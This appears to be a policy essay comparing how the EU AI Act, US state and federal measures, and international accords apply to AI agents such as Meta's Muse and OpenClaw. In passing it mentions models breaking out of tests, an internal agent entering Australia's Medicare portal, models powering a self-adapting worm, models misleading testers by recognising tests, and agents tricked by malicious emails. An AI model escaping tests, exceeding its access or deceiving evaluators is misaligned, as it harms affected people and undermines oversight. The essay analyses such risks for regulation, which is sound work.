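If Meta offered Muse in the EU and ran it on its own model, Meta would be responsible for both the model and the system, and the AI Office alone would supervise them. Whether Muse was high-risk from December 2027 would depend largely on how Meta described it. Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider consistently excludes high-risk uses in its instructions, terms and advertising. A disclaimer in the terms of service isn't enough if the advertising promotes those uses.

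On that reading, an unrestricted Muse would be high-risk because somebody might use it to rank job applicants. Meta could avoid the label by clearly ruling out hiring, credit decisions and the other listed uses everywhere it describes the product. Muse could then still read strangers' emails and spend its users' money without being classed as high-risk. The guidelines are a draft, and even the final version will not bind the courts.

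The Act mostly does not cover the home copy of OpenClaw. People who use AI for purely personal purposes have no duties as deployers, and free open-source systems are exempt unless they are high-risk or fall under the bans or the disclosure rules. Under the draft guidelines, software that people can use for anything might count as high-risk and so lose the exemption. But the high-risk duties generally fall on commercial suppliers, and it is unclear whether offering a free project that OpenAI supports counts as commercial supply. The developer of the open-weight model has duties if it offers the model in the EU, although it cannot see what a downloaded copy does.

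A small firm in Lyon that uses OpenClaw to sort job applications could take on a provider's duties, because the draft guidelines can assign them to whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. The firm controls how it uses the agent, but a business with five employees is unlikely to realise that it has become a "provider". *Boiling the Frog* (2026), which tests how agents behave over long exchanges, considers a similar case and places the duties on the company that supplies the general-purpose agent. Either answer could be right, depending on whether the supplier had ruled out use in hiring. Gardhouse and colleagues add that the original provider must normally give the new one documents, information about known faults and access for testing, but not if it had clearly specified that nobody should adapt its system for a high-risk use.

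Whether the bank's agent is high-risk depends on what it does. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, an agent that checks invoices and triggers payments is not high-risk, but one that assesses whether people are creditworthy is. Having an employee approve each decision makes no difference, because it doesn't change the system's purpose, according to Arthur Cox's *EU AI Act Commission Draft Guidelines High Risk AI Systems*. Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) explains that there is an exception for systems that don't "materially influence the outcome" of a decision. An agent that only organizes an applicant's documents might qualify, but one that scores the applicant would not. The bank also couldn't avoid the duties by having one agent collect the data and another do the scoring. *Boiling the Frog* notes that the draft guidelines treat AI systems linked in this way as a single high-risk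 system.

An agent that wrongly refused a €500 loan would be high-risk, but the bank's invoice agent would not be, even though it could send €5 million to a fraudster. This makes sense for a law meant to protect people's safety and fundamental rights, because the refused borrower may have been treated unfairly, while the bank can look after its own money. It makes less sense for personal agents, whose users can't absorb a loss as a bank can.

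### The Commission's confidence and the lawyers' doubts

In September, after AI models had repeatedly broken out of tests, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, also reports the Commission's view that the duties on advanced models apply from the start of a large training run until the model is retired. The Commission's position has some basis, since the AI Office has been able since August to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model, which is more than any American state can do under its AI safety law. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, agrees that the powers exist but says the office needs political backing, money and expertise to use them.

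Lawyers are less sure that the powers reach far enough. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher in Brussels, told Soares that the Act is product legislation focused on putting things on the market, so it is unclear what the AI Office can do about a model that causes damage during a test. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin thinks restricting a model is one of the Act's strongest tools, but notes that a company can say it has shut the model down and is using a different one.

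The Commission's defence and these doubts are mainly about models. Gardhouse and colleagues raise a more basic problem for agents already in use. The Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, which makes sense only if their tasks have correct answers. A bank can check a credit score against who later repaid, but planning a holiday or negotiating the sale of a sofa has no correct answer to check against. Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's robustness requirement comes closer to what matters, although robustness is hard to achieve in practice.

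The Commission has been more tentative about agents than about models. On its page about agents, it describes its thinking as "only preliminary" and says that the AI Office has invited bids for work on testing agents' safety and security. In April its technology chief, Henna Virkkunen, said the Act covers agents "mainly" as general-purpose systems, and that the office was still assessing the new risks (Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI agents covered by EU rules 'mainly' as general-purpose AI systems*). The Commission is probably right that the Act applies to agents, but a law can cover an agent without requiring anyone to check the permissions that make it dangerous.

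### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53 covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. When a frontier developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a report that includes the model's intended uses and any restrictions on them. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million have extra duties, including adding a summary of their assessment of catastrophic risks to the report. The law doesn't require any of these developers to get the state's permission before release.

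New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect at the start of 2027, follows California's law closely. An earlier version would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final text dropped that ban. Illinois's SB 315, which takes effect at the same time, also applies to frontier developers, according to the Institute for Law & AI. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that the California and New York laws place duties only on companies that develop models. An unsuccessful California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on auditors and on companies that supply computing power.

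Muse's developer, Meta, is large enough for these laws to apply if its models pass the threshold. But Meta would have to publish a new report when it released a new model, not when it let Muse spend more money. OpenClaw's volunteers have no duties under these laws because they haven't trained a model, and the developer of an open-weight model below the threshold has none either. The three laws don't cover the bank unless it trains frontier models itself.

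The laws cover some agents that never reach the public. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, a large frontier developer must send the state, normally every three months, a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. This is useful because the agent that got into Australia's Medicare portal was internal. But the bank's internal agent could run on the same model without the bank having to report anything to anyone.

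### Federal policy before a release

The federal government has acted mostly through voluntary agreements. The Washington Examiner's *Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government* (2026) reports that in May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) evaluate their models before release. On 2 June, President Trump signed an order creating a voluntary framework under which companies can submit their most powerful models for review up to 30 days before release. PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) compares the framework to the mandatory scheme he revoked on his first day back in office.

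Ten days later, the government issued the export-control order that kept two of Anthropic's models off the market until 1 July. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, calls this an implicit threat to every future frontier model and argues that a programme is voluntary "in name only" if the government punishes companies that don't comply. The June order states that it does not create a licensing requirement. Even so, OpenAI limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

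Withdrawing a model affects agents, but crudely. Every agent that ran on the two Anthropic models had to stop or switch to another model, whether it could move money or only summarise documents.

Outsiders can't judge how demanding the framework is, because the government and leading AI companies agreed on its terms in August but kept them private (Nolan, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, 2026). On 9 September, advocacy groups asked the president to publish the framework (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (The Information, November 2026) reports that he still hadn't. Some secrecy is reasonable, because a published list of hacking tests would help developers train models to pass them. But a small company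 can't prepare for a review if it doesn't know what the reviewers look for, and the public can't tell whether they examine agents' tools.

On 29 September, the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI). According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), it calls for four layers of control over frontier models. The company monitors its models during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the monitoring works, an outside auditor checks it again, and an independent committee of the board oversees all three. Under the accord, companies should also ensure that their models don't hack or enter systems in unintended ways, which is the part most relevant to agents.

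Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it creates no legal duty. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start", while the president's adviser David Sacks presented it as the companies accepting responsibility (Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An outside auditor could be a real improvement if it is allowed to publish its findings. None of the four layers requires a model to achieve a particular result before release. An auditor could also approve Meta's controls on its models without examining the permissions Muse requests from users.

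The only federal programme specifically about agents is the AI Agent Standards Initiative. CAISI, part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), launched it on 17 February. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three strands of work: industry-led standards, open protocols for connecting agents, and research into their security and identity. NIST also plans security evaluations to help consumers compare agents (NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026)). A trustworthy comparison of how often malicious emails trick different agents would be useful, but the guidelines are voluntary and the initiative is also meant to speed up adoption.

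| Federal measure | What a company must do before release | Models or agents |
|---|---|---|
| June order | Nothing, but it may submit a model for review | Models |
| Export controls on Anthropic | Nothing, since they applied to models already released | Models |
| September accord | Nothing by law, but the signatories promised the four layers of control | Models, including any that hack other systems |
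| NIST's initiative | Nothing | Agents |

Proposals for stricter laws still mostly focus on models. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) calls for mandatory government vetting of frontier models before public release. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act would base companies' duties on training compute, revenue and spending on AI. The blog post *Congress moves at tech pace* estimates that about five companies would be in the Act's top tier, where an independent organisation would assess them continually. The Act would not cover a start-up that built a popular payment agent on one of those companies' models unless the start-up also trained a large model of its own.

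### Should the law look at tools instead?

Matias and Zhang (2026), of Cornell University's Citizens and Technology (CAT) Lab, argue in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models* that New York's law targets the wrong thing because rules based on computing power cannot account for agents. They would judge risk by an agent's autonomy, its tools, and the setting in which people use it. They also want incident reporting to cover everyone who supplies or deploys an agent, because the developer of an open-weight model usually can't see what happens to it.

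Their most worrying evidence is a University of Toronto experiment, published in June 2026, which showed that publicly available models running on local machines could power a computer worm that changes its strategy as it spreads from device to device. The worm was dangerous because a model could act repeatedly on other people's computers, and a state that monitors only the largest developers would not be watching those computers. Models are also becoming more efficient, so a fixed threshold misses more capable models each year.

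The objection is that these criteria are much harder to measure than computing power, and easier to dispute. A developer can calculate the operations used in training from its own records, and a regulator can check the arithmetic, but autonomy has no comparable unit. For example, a coding agent that writes and runs new programs but asks its user to approve each one would rank at the highest level of autonomy on Mitchell and colleagues' scale, because it writes its own code. It would rank one level lower on the Knight Institute's scale, because the user signs off on what it does. If a legal duty began at the highest level, the developer would prefer the Knight Institute's scale.

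Classifying tools is difficult too. Human experts agreed with only 81% of the labels in Stein's study of agents' tools. If the disagreements were independent, an agent with ten tools would have a 12% chance (0.81¹⁰) of having no disputed labels. The setting may be the hardest of the three to determine. The EU already classifies systems by intended use, which Gardhouse and colleagues say is difficult to know in advance for general-purpose agents.

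The objection is strong against a general score for autonomy, but much weaker against a short list of facts about what an agent can do. An inspector could check in an afternoon whether the agent's default settings let it send money, permanently delete files or write to strangers without asking. A law could require independent tests before any agent with one of those powers is released to more than, say, 100,000 people. It would cover a national launch of Muse but not a calculator that runs all day. The developer would need new tests when it added a payment tool, even if the model stayed the same.

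This approach also fits another of Matias and Zhang's concerns, that the way developers train some models gives the models an incentive to mislead testers. A model might behave well because it has recognised a test, but testers can still check whether its email tool works without approval.

Some developers would ship an agent with the powers switched off and then encourage users to switch them on, so the rule would have to cover settings that developers promote. The rule would do little about OpenClaw, because although anyone can inspect its default settings, nobody can count its users or stop a volunteer from publishing a more permissive version.

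Computing power is a poor guide to whether an agent should be allowed to pay a stranger, but it would still be useful for deciding which models to examine for hacking or weapons knowledge, because those dangers come from the model itself and arise before anyone builds a product.

### The Paris Call and the Manchester Compact

Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on 9 November 2026. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (November 2026), they promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to use outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk.

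A signatory could reasonably decide that an agent with access to people's bank accounts needs outside testing, but the Call leaves that decision to the signatory. Because OpenAI signed, critics can at least cite the Call if the company gives its Dots agents new powers without such a test. Meta, Google, the United States and China didn't sign, so the Call doesn't commit anyone to act on Muse.

On 30 November, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a wider agreement, the "Manchester Compact", which Britain would pursue while it chairs the G20 group of large economies in 2027. The UK Prime Minister's Office says in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. No country has yet committed to anything under it. Human oversight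 matters most for agents, but the phrase could mean that a person approves every large payment or only that a company employs someone to watch a dashboard.

According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the EU is also interested in a global deal now that the American midterm elections are over. A parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill in September, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). Waiting for those principles disadvantages British users of personal agents, because the principles would need agreement within the G20, which includes the United States and China, while Britain could make its own rule on payments or deletions without the agreement of either.
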